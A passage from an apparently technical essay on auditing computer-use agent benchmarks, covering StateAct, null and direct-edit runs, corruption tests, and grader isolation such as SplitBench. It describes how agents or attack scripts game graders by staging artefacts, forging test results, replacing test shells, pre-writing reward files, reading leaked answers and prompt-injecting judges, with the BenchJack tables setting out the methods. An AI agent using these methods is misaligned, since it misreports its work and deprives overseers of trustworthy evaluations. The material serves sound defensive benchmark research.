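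*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) goes further and describes the whole desktop as a program that the agent can only partly see, where every action is code that the environment runs. This is literally true of OSWorld, where agents send even their mouse clicks as Python. But a click sent as Python still makes the application do its usual work, whereas a write to the application's files may not.

Yang and colleagues built software on this argument, also called StateAct, which is a harness for Claude Opus 4.8. Its main agent has a command line, Python and a file editor, but no mouse or keyboard. It looks for where an application stores its data and works on that data directly. If it can't find the data, or if the effect exists only on the screen (dragging something across a canvas, for instance), it hands that part of the task to a GUI subagent, a separate model session that works through screenshots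 and clicks. Before a run ends, another session inspects the saved result without access to the agent's account of its work, and can send the result back for correction up to three times.

The GUI subagent took part in 28 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks and accounted for 1.1% of the main agent's steps. These figures understate the interface's importance. Each handover counts as one step for the main agent, and counting the subagent's own turns raises its share to about 11%. A separate subagent handles browser work by reading the DOM, running JavaScript and clicking on elements by name. According to XLANG Lab, 62 of the 108 tasks require a browser, so some of the 80 tasks that didn't use the GUI subagent still involved interface work.

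| Configuration | Tasks completed in full | Mean partial score |
|---|---|---|
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Same model, reference screenshot harness | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct without the final inspection | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| StateAct without its plan and memory management | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| StateAct with GUI control moved to the main agent | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
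| StateAct with a weaker model as GUI subagent | 18.5% | 43.2% |

StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, compared with about $72 for the reference harness. Output fell only from 224,000 tokens to 100,000, so most of the saving must come from input, probably because the model processes far fewer screenshots. The reference result comes from XLANG Lab's own runs and was the best public score at the time. The strongest other baselines were Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 18.2% of tasks at about $34 per task, and GPT-5.5, which completed 13.0% at about $25.

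The gain over the reference harness is about seven tasks out of 108, and the paper gives no confidence interval. The two set-ups also differ in more than access to program state, since StateAct adds the final inspection, memory management and division of labour. Moving GUI control back to the main agent hurt performance more than removing either the final inspection or the memory management, which supports the view that working on state matters most. But an agent with only a command line did worse than the screenshot agent. That version also lacked subagents and the final inspection, so the missing GUI may not explain the whole drop.

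Access to state helped little or not at all when the task depended on something else. Yang and colleagues exclude visual work, such as image editing and page layout, from their claim. StateAct completed none of the six tasks that require the agent to stop and ask the user a question, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed one each. On OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks are much shorter, StateAct scored 78.4%, close to the reference harness's 77.3%.

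StateAct no longer has the highest score on OSWorld 2.0. Snorkel AI, the benchmark's data partner, lists the newer Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% on its OSWorld 2.0 page, using a tool that lets the model send several actions at once. Only StateAct's comparison of two harnesses on the same model is therefore still relevant to the argument for code.

### What OSWorld 2.0 allows

OSWorld 2.0 has permissive scoring, but its stated purpose is to make "GUI-based operation itself the central object of evaluation". XLANG Lab contrasts it with Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks in which the GUI is one tool among several and graphical software is listed as the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. In XLANG Lab's experiments, the models saw screenshots and acted by mouse and keyboard. For the self-hosted websites, the paper describes an agent that works only through the browser, "as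 a normal user would".

The scoring enforces none of this, because the evaluator checks the final state so that different ways of solving a task can all earn credit. The virtual machine also has a terminal that an agent can open with the mouse. In the runs XLANG Lab analysed, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions, nearly as many as clicks. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces in 77 of its 108 runs, compared with 15 of Opus 4.7's. (GPT-5.5 classified the runs, and people then verified the classifications.) The paper describes such strategies as solution styles, and notes that in one task an agent can succeed either through the GUI or by editing the state directly.

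StateAct therefore breaks no scoring rule. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also gives its agent shell commands in the same virtual machine and uses the benchmark's own evaluator. It says that the official baselines typically rely on GUI actions only. That is accurate about the tools those models received, but it is misleading about what they did, because a model with only a keyboard can type a script into a terminal. When StateAct edits a local file directly, it does what the baselines did through a terminal window. Its use of JavaScript in the browser fits less well with the paper's description of a normal user.

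### The case against reading the score as interface skill

Epoch AI's reviewers judged that about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld can be done with a terminal alone. In a further 30%, the intended workflow uses the GUI, but scripts can replace much of it. This is especially common in spreadsheet tasks, because Python libraries can edit the files. Higher scores on these tasks, which make up nearly half of the benchmark, may therefore reflect better scripting without any improvement in GUI use.

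One of the review's two authors categorized all 361 tasks. The other gave a second opinion on a random sample, and the percentages are based on how often the two agreed. The percentages reflect judgements about what an agent could do and don't measure how often agents do it. The review doesn't give the sample size or define "much of the GUI use" exactly. The figures also apply to one version of a benchmark whose maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions since a major revision in July 2025.

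The reviewers looked at some real runs and often saw models with code tools use software packages that can replace GUI work. They also saw models do this when their harness provided no code tool. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to collect contact details from several documents into a spreadsheet, installed two Python libraries for handling tables. Epoch AI didn't count how often this happens.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results table, has a separate GUI list for models without extra coding tools and a column showing whether each entry had them. In the version of 7 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% in the GUI list, while the best entry of any kind scores 90.2%. The column records only the tools that the harness offered. A model marked "No" may still have opened a terminal and written a script, so the 86.0% isn't a pure measure of GUI skill.

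Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They replaced the model in StateAct's GUI subagent with their own smaller one, SFR-CUA, and kept Opus 4.8 as the main agent. Working alone on OSWorld-Verified, SFR-CUA has a mean partial score of 66.9%, against 80.9% for Opus 4.8. StateAct scores 81.1% with SFR-CUA as the subagent and 81.9% with Opus 4.8. Two systems with very different skill at using a GUI can therefore get nearly the same score on this benchmark.

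On OSWorld 2.0, the same replacement cut the partial score from 61.6% to 43.2%. Some of its tasks evidently depend on a few steps that only a capable GUI model can carry out, even when the agent completes most of the task with code. The objection is therefore weaker for OSWorld 2.0 than for the original benchmark, and researchers have to establish for each benchmark how far its scores reflect interface skill.

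### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute disappears once someone specifies which ability the score is meant to measure. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a benchmark of broad computer use and objects only to treating the resulting score as a measure of GUI skill. Yang and colleagues claim that their harness completes more work at lower cost, not that it is better at clicking, so both positions can be correct about the same run.

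Several benchmarks have avoided the problem by specifying what they measure. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds tools to OSWorld that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, and tests how agents use them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks are designed to combine graphical, command-line, code and browser work. In such a benchmark, writing a file with a script needs no special justification.

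It also helps to specify which kind of code is meant. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores a website in advance, records its pages and controls, and then writes one program for the whole task. The program clicks the site's own buttons and types into its own fields, and the component that runs it blocks direct access to files and the network. The agent completed 91.2% of 655 WebArena tasks. Although it uses code, the site's pages and server still do all their usual work, so most objections to a direct edit don't apply. A ban on "scripts" would exclude this agent along with route D. The result doesn't show how well a model copes with a page it has never seen, because the agent had already mapped the site.

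People who favour allowing code are right that a benchmark of useful work shouldn't fail a correct spreadsheet because the agent filled it in with Python, and that banning coding tools doesn't stop agents from using code. But their critics are right that a score earned this way is weak evidence of how well an agent can use software that offers no files, commands or database to work on, where it has only the screen.

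People who agree on the ability being measured can still disagree about whether a direct edit leaves work undone and whether the agent was entitled to use its access. The benchmark's author can settle the first question factually, by comparing the effects of the two routes, but defining the measured skill doesn't settle the second, which is about permission. In the hotel booking example, a benchmark's author could claim to test only booking outcomes, leave out the moving pop-up, and accept the final page as complete. The author would still have to decide whether an agent may search a site's code for internal addresses and use them with a customer's login.

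## Auditing a benchmark for tasks that accept direct edits

Once the author has decided which direct edits should fail, an auditor can test whether the evaluator fails them. The audit has five steps, ordered roughly from least to most laborious.

1. Read the grading code and fill in the worksheet.
2. Do a null run on every task.
3. Do a direct-edit run on every task, or on a random sample if there are too many.
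4. Take a correct result, corrupt something the user would care about, and confirm that the score falls.
5. Inspect a sample of real runs by hand.

The auditor also needs a control, which is a run that does the task properly through the application. If the control fails, the task or its evaluator is broken, and a direct edit that fails on the same task proves nothing. For order 1042, the full set of test runs looks like this:

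| Test run | State it leaves | Right verdict | Verdict of the shop's query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Order cancelled, with refund, stock, email and log entry | pass | pass |
| Null run | Order still processing | fail | fail |
| Direct-edit run | Status changed and nothing else | fail | pass |
| Corrupted result: wrong refund | As the control, but the refund is for the wrong amount | fail | pass |
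| Corrupted result: extra change | As the control, but order 1043 is also cancelled | fail | pass |

The query gives the correct result for the control and the null run, the two cases a benchmark's author is most likely to have tried, and the wrong result for the other three.

### Reading the grading code

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of 43 items that can guide an audit. Zhu, Jin and colleagues drew it from 17 widely used benchmarks, faults that others had reported and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist is based on two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and outcome validity when a positive verdict means that the agent succeeded.

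Route D breaks outcome validity, because the query passes a run that left the customer without a refund. A script that fills in the officers' names correctly preserves outcome validity, but it breaks task validity if the benchmark is supposed to measure skill with a spreadsheet program, because the agent passed without using one.

Three items on the checklist concern evaluators that compare states:

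- The expected result should include every state that a successful run could reach.
- The comparison should cover parts of the state that the task should leave alone, as well as the parts it should change.
- The expected state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to match it.

Zhu and colleagues judged that WebArena and OSWorld satisfied the first and third items but not the second. τ-bench, which compares the whole database, satisfied the first two but not the third, because in some of its tasks the correct final state is the initial one. The third item gives little protection against direct edits. Complexity stops an agent from reaching the expected state by accident, but an agent that can work out that state can write it with a script, however complex it is.

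Of the ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their results were reported.

Reading can still miss vulnerabilities. The assessment of OSWorld recorded none in its implementation, and the assessment of WebArena recorded that agents couldn't reach the files containing the reference answers. Less than a year later, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contradicted both entries by running attacks on the two benchmarks. An auditor should therefore use the third step to test any claim that an agent cannot reach something.

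The auditor should also read the code of any tools that write the evidence. The protection τ-bench gets from its fixed tools, for example, depends on those tools working as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the descriptions of 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks with their code and confirmed seven defects. One is in the telecom domain of τ²-bench, in the tool that adds data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active, but the check appears in the code only as a comment. When called on a suspended line, the tool added 40 GB, created an $80 bill and reported success. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect, so an auditor who only replays those solutions won't find it.

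A more extreme case is MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with electronic health records. When an agent sends a request to change a record, the harness checks the request's format and returns a message that it "executed successfully", without changing the record. The grader uses that message as evidence. The benchmark's paper discloses that the harness performs no writes, but nothing the agent reads mentions this. A score on these tasks therefore shows whether the agent sent the right request.

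An automated checker can help with this reading, but a clean report from one doesn't show that a benchmark is free of defects. The checker that Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote missed most of the defects they had planted to test it. Usually its rules covered the missed defect, but none of its test calls triggered it.

### Null runs

A null run requires no knowledge of the task, so an auditor can script one for the whole benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. Parts of their paper give the 38% for τ-bench without qualification, but their detailed results give it for the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had solved 35% of the airline tasks.

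An agent that does nothing can pass tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and refuses, which also leaves the database unchanged. To tell the two agents apart, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as what the agent told the customer or whether it looked up the booking.

τ-bench also measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts. A real agent's score usually drops as k grows, but the do-nothing agent scores 38% for any k, so it compares better with real agents at higher k.

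Several other agents do no useful work, and a thorough audit tries each kind that the benchmark might reward:

- An agent that declares failure at once. This passes OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks, or 8% of the benchmark, whereas an agent that stops silently might not.
- An agent that sends an empty answer. On WebArena tasks whose reference answer is "N/A", the language model that acts as judge accepted an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues put the do-nothing agent's pass rate there at 4.4%.
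- An agent that outputs everything it can find. On τ-bench, one that printed the whole database passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks.
- An agent that hands back the starting file. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, a post from the data company Scale AI, report that weak checks can give blank templates or unedited originals more than 80%.

The last case is a reason to record the null run's score as well as whether it passed. If a benchmark gives partial credit and the untouched file already scores 0.8, an agent that scores 0.85 has done very little.

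Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers treats any null score above zero as a flaw in the evaluation logic. This is too strict for a task where refusing is the right answer and the database is the only evidence, but it is still a sensible default because designers must then explain each null pass.

### Direct-edit runs

For a direct-edit run, the auditor resets the environment and takes one row of the worksheet. The auditor writes the graded value, or every value the checks read if the task has several checks, using only the account and tools that the harness gives the agent. The auditor makes no other changes before the official evaluator runs.

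The auditor should also try direct edits that require access the agent lacks, but record them separately. For example, editing τ-bench's database files by hand would pass the final-state comparison, but an agent could do this only if someone gave it a command line.

A failed direct edit needs rechecking, because the auditor may have made a mistake. For example, a script that writes "Cancelled" where the application stores "cancelled" will fail the check, but the same script with the correct word would pass. A successful edit may be a fair pass, as with the VS Code settings file, so the auditor can use the four questions from the previous section to decide which passes count as defects.

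An evaluator sometimes checks only for a trace that the real work would leave. CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable web applications, tested for one kind of attack by looking for a particular command in the database log. The log could contain the command even if the database had not executed it, so an agent could pass the check without carrying out the attack. Zhu and colleagues found that this check inflated agents' measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

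### BenchJack: automated attacks on ten benchmarks

Writing a direct edit for each of several hundred tasks takes a long time, and Wang and colleagues automated much of this work. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to audit a benchmark (Anthropic's Claude Code in the published results). The coding agent first maps the benchmark, finding its official entry point, its scoring functions and the places where data that an agent controls reaches the evaluator. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw and lists the tasks that each suspected flaw affects. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible without solving any.

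The attack must go through the benchmark's official entry point and not alter the benchmark before the run. It may use only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation. Without these rules, an auditor could "break" any benchmark by rewriting its grader, which would not show what an agent could do.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Relation to direct edits |
|---|---|---|
| V1: Isolation failure | Agent and evaluator share an environment | Allows direct edits and tampering |
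| V2: Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Leaked answer |
| V3: Remote code execution | The evaluator runs text from the agent as code | Tampering |
| V4: Prompt injection | The agent's answer can instruct the language model that judges it | Tampering |
| V5: Weak string matching | The comparison accepts too many answers | Lowers the standard an edit has to meet |
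| V6: Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring skips a check or passes by default | May need no edit at all |
| V7: Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator believes data that the agent could have written | The usual cause of an accepted direct edit |
| V8: Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't need | Gives the agent more places to write |

The eight classes don't separate direct edits from leaked answers and tampering, so readers can't tell from the totals how many tasks accept direct edits.

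BenchJack reported 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks and produced a working attack on each benchmark. Nine of the attacks passed nearly all tasks. The attack on AgentBench, a collection of different kinds of task, passed 300 of 903. Each attack confirms only the flaws it uses, so some of the 219 may be unconfirmed.

On OSWorld, the attack is credited with passing all 369 tasks, but this total combines several routes. For roughly 300 tasks, the evaluator takes its evidence from the agent's virtual machine, and Wang and colleagues found that an agent could stage the minimum artefact needed to pass without doing the underlying work. This is the finding about direct edits, and it covers about four fifths of the benchmark. A further 30 passes come from declaring failure on the impossible tasks. The remaining route is tampering with the grader. For one task, the grader ran text from the virtual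 machine as code on the host, where an attack could overwrite the score of every other task. The paper's account of the attack gives no separate pass rate for staged artefacts, so "roughly 300" should be read as the number of tasks whose evidence the agent could fabricate.

That number is much higher than Epoch AI's estimate that scripts could do nearly half of OSWorld's tasks. Epoch AI counted only scripts that do the task, while BenchJack looked for any output that would pass the check, whether or not the task was done.

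The attack on WebArena passed all 812 tasks mainly by using leaked answers. The agent's browser could open the benchmark's task files, which contain the reference answers, on the machine that ran the harness, and the attack submitted those answers. For checks that read a page, it used a stand-in page that repeated the required text. This resembles a direct edit, but it also depended on reading the answer first. Where a language model judged the answer, the program that stood in for the agent's model also answered as the judge, so those passes don't show that an independent judge would have accepted the answer. The 812 passes are therefore weak evidence of whether WebArena's database and page checks accept edited state.

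BenchJack shows what an agent could exploit, but not what models do in ordinary runs. A script replaced the model and followed an attack written by an auditor that had read the grading code. A model under test usually hasn't read that code and may well do the task as asked. The 369 passes on OSWorld therefore don't justify discounting a published OSWorld score by any particular amount, but they are a reason to examine the runs behind it.

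### Corrupting a correct result

A direct-edit run starts with no work done and adds only what the evaluator reads. In a corruption test, the auditor instead starts from a correct result and breaks one thing that matters to the user. If the score doesn't fall, no check covers that part of the result, and an agent could leave it out or get it wrong without losing points.

The change should be small and serious. In the table of officers, the auditor might swap the names for two branches, so the table is still complete and every name is real. It is best to write down the expected verdict first, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an undetected error wasn't important.

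Shi and colleagues at Scale AI ran such a test on evaluators for office work. They had used coding models to generate 603 programmatic verifiers, all of which gave their reference answers the full score of 1.0. They then took 38 tasks from the company's training data, which includes work in finance, law and engineering, and changed the most important number in each finished document. All 38 verifiers still passed the corrupted documents.

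| Response to the corrupted document | Verifiers |
|---|---|
| Full score | 25 |
| Score reduced by between 0.4% and 10.7% | 13 |
| Document failed | 0 |

The two groups need different repairs. The 25 verifiers had no check that caught the wrong number. The other 13 caught it, but only as one item in a weighted average, and the other items outweighed it. For those, the post recommends a hard gate, a check that fails the whole document if the main fact is wrong.

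The result is a strong reason not to trust an evaluator just because it accepts the reference answer, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Coding models wrote all these verifiers, and people might have written better ones. The post doesn't explain how Scale AI chose the 38 tasks. The tasks also don't come from OSWorld 2.0, which the post criticizes on other grounds.

One criticism concerns task 010, in which the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 while two weaker models scored 1. In task 018, the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. According to the post, an agent that schedules the meeting with slightly different formatting or timing gets zero, the same as an agent that never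 tried.

Both complaints are about correct or nearly correct work that fails, so they don't show that OSWorld 2.0 accepts direct edits. The first is also weaker than it sounds, because a strong model can make a fatal mistake in a task that a weaker one gets right, and the post doesn't say what the leading model got wrong. Shi and colleagues favour failing a document outright for one wrong headline number, so they are objecting to grading the entire task this way, with no partial credit for the steps that went well. Most of OSWorld 2.0 does give partial credit.

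Scale AI has a commercial interest in its claims about OSWorld 2.0, which is a good reason to check them independently. It supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, and the post promotes the company's method of building verifiers, which includes a corruption test before release. Anyone with a reference answer and the grading code can repeat the corruption test without relying on the company's word.

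If a language model does the grading, the auditor should first run it several times on the uncorrupted result. Scale AI's own judge gave three identical copies of one output 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. With that much variation, a fall of 0.1 after a corruption doesn't show that the judge detected it. The judge also gave a memo known to be perfect only 0.5, because the software that prepared its input had left out the charts. It marked the items about the missing charts as correct, so a corrupted chart would have passed.

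An auditor can also test an evaluator by altering the record of a run. *EnvOS* (2026) changes selected evidence in archived runs and checks whether the evaluation reaches a verdict fixed beforehand. In one set of 28 altered records, a scorer that reconstructed the outcome from the evidence gave the expected verdict every time, while a replay of the original evaluator's checks did so only 10 times. A separate model wrote these cases with knowledge of how the scoring worked, and the paper doesn't claim the result as blind validation.

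An audit's results depend heavily on the expected verdicts. The same paper includes a second set of 56 cases, designed by another coding agent, and disputes the expected verdict in 19 of them. It also distinguishes an evaluator that rejects a corrupted record from one that returns no verdict. An auditor should count these outcomes separately too, because a grader that crashes on a corrupted file has not detected the corruption.

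### Inspecting runs by hand

All the tests so far check for failures the auditor thought of. Reading real runs can reveal others, including correct work that the evaluator rejects. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* is a good model for the procedure. It drew 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, using a recorded random seed and spreading the sample across agents and applications. It used eight further runs only to refine the labelling instructions.

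Two language models from different companies independently labelled each run as a real failure, a wrong verdict, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed and 30 on which they had agreed, 104 in total, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The remaining 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

| Benchmark | Failed runs inspected | Evaluator rejected correct work | Broken task | Verdicts that were wrong |
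|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is 10.4% to 22.0%. One broken OSWorld task involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

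The audit's sample contained only failed runs, so it can't estimate how often evaluators pass work they should reject. Accepted direct edits would be among those wrongly passed runs, so an auditor looking for them must also sample passing runs. The reviewer should label each pass for whether the agent did what the instruction asked and, separately, whether it wrote to the evidence source other than through the application's ordinary operation.

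The failing runs are still worth checking, because the same benchmarks can both pass wrong answers and fail acceptable ones. Zhu and colleagues estimate that loose answer matching and an unreliable judge inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In one case the judge accepted a journey time of 45 plus 8 minutes when the right answer was 63. But in about a fifth of the WebArena failures in the sample above, the answer matching had rejected an acceptable answer. One figure can't be subtracted from the other, because the first is in points of the total score and the second is a share of failed runs.

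OSWorld also has errors in both directions. It accepts staged artefacts, but Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had stopped working because the evaluators relied on elements that live websites had since changed or removed. They report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points in that section. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, an agent would lose that much only if it would otherwise have completed every broken task. A benchmark author who made every check stricter to reject staged artefacts, without looking at failures like these, could make the scores less accurate overall.

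### How many tasks to test

An auditor can do null runs on every task because they take little effort. Direct-edit runs and hand inspection often take too much effort to do on every task, so the auditor has to decide how much a sample with no problems proves about the rest.

Let p be the share of tasks that accept a direct edit they should reject. If the auditor draws n tasks at random, the chance that none of them accepts one is about (1 − p)^n. The largest p that a clean sample can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

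p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60 this gives 0.049, so even if none of 60 randomly drawn tasks fail, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. A convenient approximation is 3/n.

| Tasks tested, with no failures | True rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In a benchmark the size of OSWorld, which has 369 tasks, a rate of 4.9% would be 18 tasks. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 16 tasks, because the 60 audited tasks are a sizeable share of the benchmark. If one of the 60 does accept a direct edit, the upper limit on the rate rises to 7.7%.

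The formula assumes that the auditor drew the tasks at random. Suspicious tasks are also worth testing, but their results should be counted separately. The formula also assumes that the auditor finds a working direct edit for every task that has one. If the auditor's attempts find only half of the vulnerable tasks, a sample of 60 with no successful edits is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%.

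A random sample can estimate how common flaws are, but it is a poor way to find them all. Wang and colleagues found that most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. An auditor will find a flaw that affects every task within the first few tasks. But a random sample of 60 OSWorld tasks has only a 16% chance of including any particular task, so it will probably miss a flaw that affects just one. OSWorld also has 134 different metric functions, more than twice the number of tasks in the sample. The auditor should therefore read every grading function and test at least one task for each, then use the random sample to estimate how common flaws are.

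A hand audit can miss a verifier's errors, as it did with WorkArena. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed WorkArena runs, but with so few runs the true error rate could still be nearly 12%. Checking failed runs also reveals only successes wrongly marked as failures. Abrich's runs with an extra filled field showed that the WorkArena verifier also passes runs that should fail.

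## Protecting the evaluator's evidence from the agent

After an audit, the benchmark's author has a list of checks that an agent can fool. The author can tighten these checks one at a time, or restrict the agent's access to block whole groups of attacks. Most such restrictions protect the grader and its answers, and only a few prevent the agent from editing state directly. Restrictions can also make a task less realistic or block valid ways of completing it.

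### Grading outside the agent's machine

If the grader runs on the machine where the agent worked, the agent may be able to read the grader's files, edit its code or replace a program it calls. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much running the grader on a separate machine would help. The researchers reviewed 419 recorded episodes in which agents exploited, or tried to exploit, 178 tasks from three benchmarks, and judged whether a given measure would have made the agent's route impossible in each one.

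Running the grader in a separate environment would have protected 82–95% of the vulnerable tasks against four kinds of flaw: the agent seeing hidden material, altering trusted files, passing undeclared content to the grader, or supplying the reward data itself. The estimates come from past runs, so they don't show whether the agents would have found another exploit.

A separate grader still has a problem if it must run code that the agent wrote, because that code can report false results. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this with SplitBench, a framework that divides the work among three places:

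1. The agent works in its own environment.
2. SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed into a fresh environment and runs them there on the test inputs.
3. A separate component, the Oracle, holds the expected answers, receives only the outputs and decides the verdict.

Code that takes over the second environment can send back any output, but the correct answers aren't there to copy.

Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks to SplitBench, drawing on two benchmarks of command-line work and software engineering. They also wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, partly because a conversion counted as complete only when it rejected the attacks on it. On ordinary attempts, the old and new graders agreed 98.7% of the time.

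The main drawback was that 22 tasks weren't converted. Fourteen conflicted with the design, for example because the agent had to leave a service running, needed special privileges or had to meet a speed target. SplitBench doesn't yet cover desktop and browser benchmarks such as OSWorld, because the result of many of their tasks is the state of a running system, not just a set of files.

### Reading from a fresh session

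Reading from a fresh browser session blocks route C, and authors can apply the same idea to a whole machine. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of graphical work in older software, starts each run in a new Windows virtual machine made from a fixed image. It records the relevant state before and after the run and discards all changes after grading, so work left over from an earlier run can't make a later run pass.

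SplitBench also uses a fresh environment for each test or group of tests. In one command-line task, the agent writes a program that must work in both Python and C. The original tests ran the Python version first, and that version could replace the compiled C program with one that printed the expected answer. Running the two in separate environments prevents this.

A fresh session can also lose correct work. Houlamy and colleagues left five tasks out of their comparison of graders because a copy of the files didn't include a running server, software installed elsewhere or file permissions. In OSWorld's email task, the evidence is a message window the agent was asked to open, so restarting the mail program for a clean reading could erase it.

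### Taking expected values from a protected source

An evaluator compares its evidence with an expected value, and in some OSWorld tasks both come from the agent's virtual machine. Suppose an agent must count the photos in a folder and save the number to a file, and the evaluator gets the expected value by counting the photos after the run. The agent could delete all the photos, write "0" and pass.

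The author can prevent this by counting the photos before the run and storing the number on the host. But a stored value can go out of date, so tasks whose right answer changes, such as finding a paper's citation count, still need a live source that the agent can't edit.

Secret values also have to stay out of the grading code. In one SplitBench conversion, a comment in the Oracle's code stated the answer to a chess problem, and an attacker that could read the code used it. Secrecy doesn't help when the instruction reveals the answer. For example, an agent asked to cancel order 1042 can guess that the evaluator checks for "cancelled".

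### Restricting accounts, networks and actions

The most direct defence against route D is to take away the agent's database login. Staff who cancel orders through the admin pages don't need one, so removing it keeps the benchmark realistic and blocks no legitimate route. Restricting access this way is harder on a desktop, where a spreadsheet program and a Python script usually run under the same account and can write the same file.

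Zheng and colleagues estimated that an account without administrator rights would have protected about half of the tasks in which agents could see hidden material or alter trusted files. However, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for benchmark authors, favors unrestricted access because agents can waste time working around permissions, which makes a task hard in uninteresting ways. This suits a task about administering a machine, but withholding a database login from a shop assistant imposes only the normal limits of the job.

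Network restrictions have a similar trade-off. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents, found that an open network leaks solutions and a blocked one limits what agents can do. SplitBench compromises with a list of allowed sites for each task, although an allowed site may publish the solution. In the episodes that Zheng and colleagues studied, blocking the network would have protected only 2% of the vulnerable tasks, because most of the exploits were local. That figure is of little use for judging web benchmarks, whose agents need a network connection.

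SplitBench's restrictions had no consistent effect on ordinary scores. In two rounds, GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 tasks each time in the original environment, compared with 140 and 134 in SplitBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 in the original, compared with 118 and 125 in SplitBench.

A benchmark author can also limit the agent to the actions that the task needs, as τ-bench does with its fixed tools. On a desktop, an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal, so the author would also have to remove the terminal and any other program that can run scripts. This would make the machine less realistic and exclude correct solutions, such as a Python script that fills blank cells in a spreadsheet. An author who accepts such scripts as doing the task shouldn't block them.

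These protections sometimes stop honest work. *Avalon-M1* reports that they blocked legitimate software builds. It recommends measuring their effect on real runs, treating alarms as information and making it possible to reconsider a block.

Protecting the evidence can leave task success almost unchanged, though. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* combined strict output formats, protected grading files, extra checks on intermediate steps and reduced file access. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%. Strict formats and protected files together, without the other measures, cut exploits by 41.5%, and reduced file access alone cut them by 36.9%. All of the agents worked with a command line and files, so the result doesn't show how similar restrictions would affect task success on a desktop.

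### BenchJack's repair study

After breaking ten benchmarks with BenchJack, Wang and colleagues tested whether a coding agent could repair them. In each round, the coding agent patched the benchmark against the latest attack, and BenchJack then searched for a new one. One round of patching stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack found a new attack on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks that the renewed attack passed | Main method |
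|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) | Gave one answer containing every number from 0 to 999 and words such as "yes" and "no" |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) | Waited, then declared the task impossible |
| AgentBench | 135 of 903 (15%) | Replaced programs that the checks used |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) | Forged test results |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) | Altered a software library that the grader also used |
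| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) | Forged test results |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | Replaced the test programs with fakes too large for the clean-up script to delete |
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 (95%) | Replaced the shell that ran the tests |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) | Recovered the hidden labels from public data |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) | Wrote the reward file in advance |

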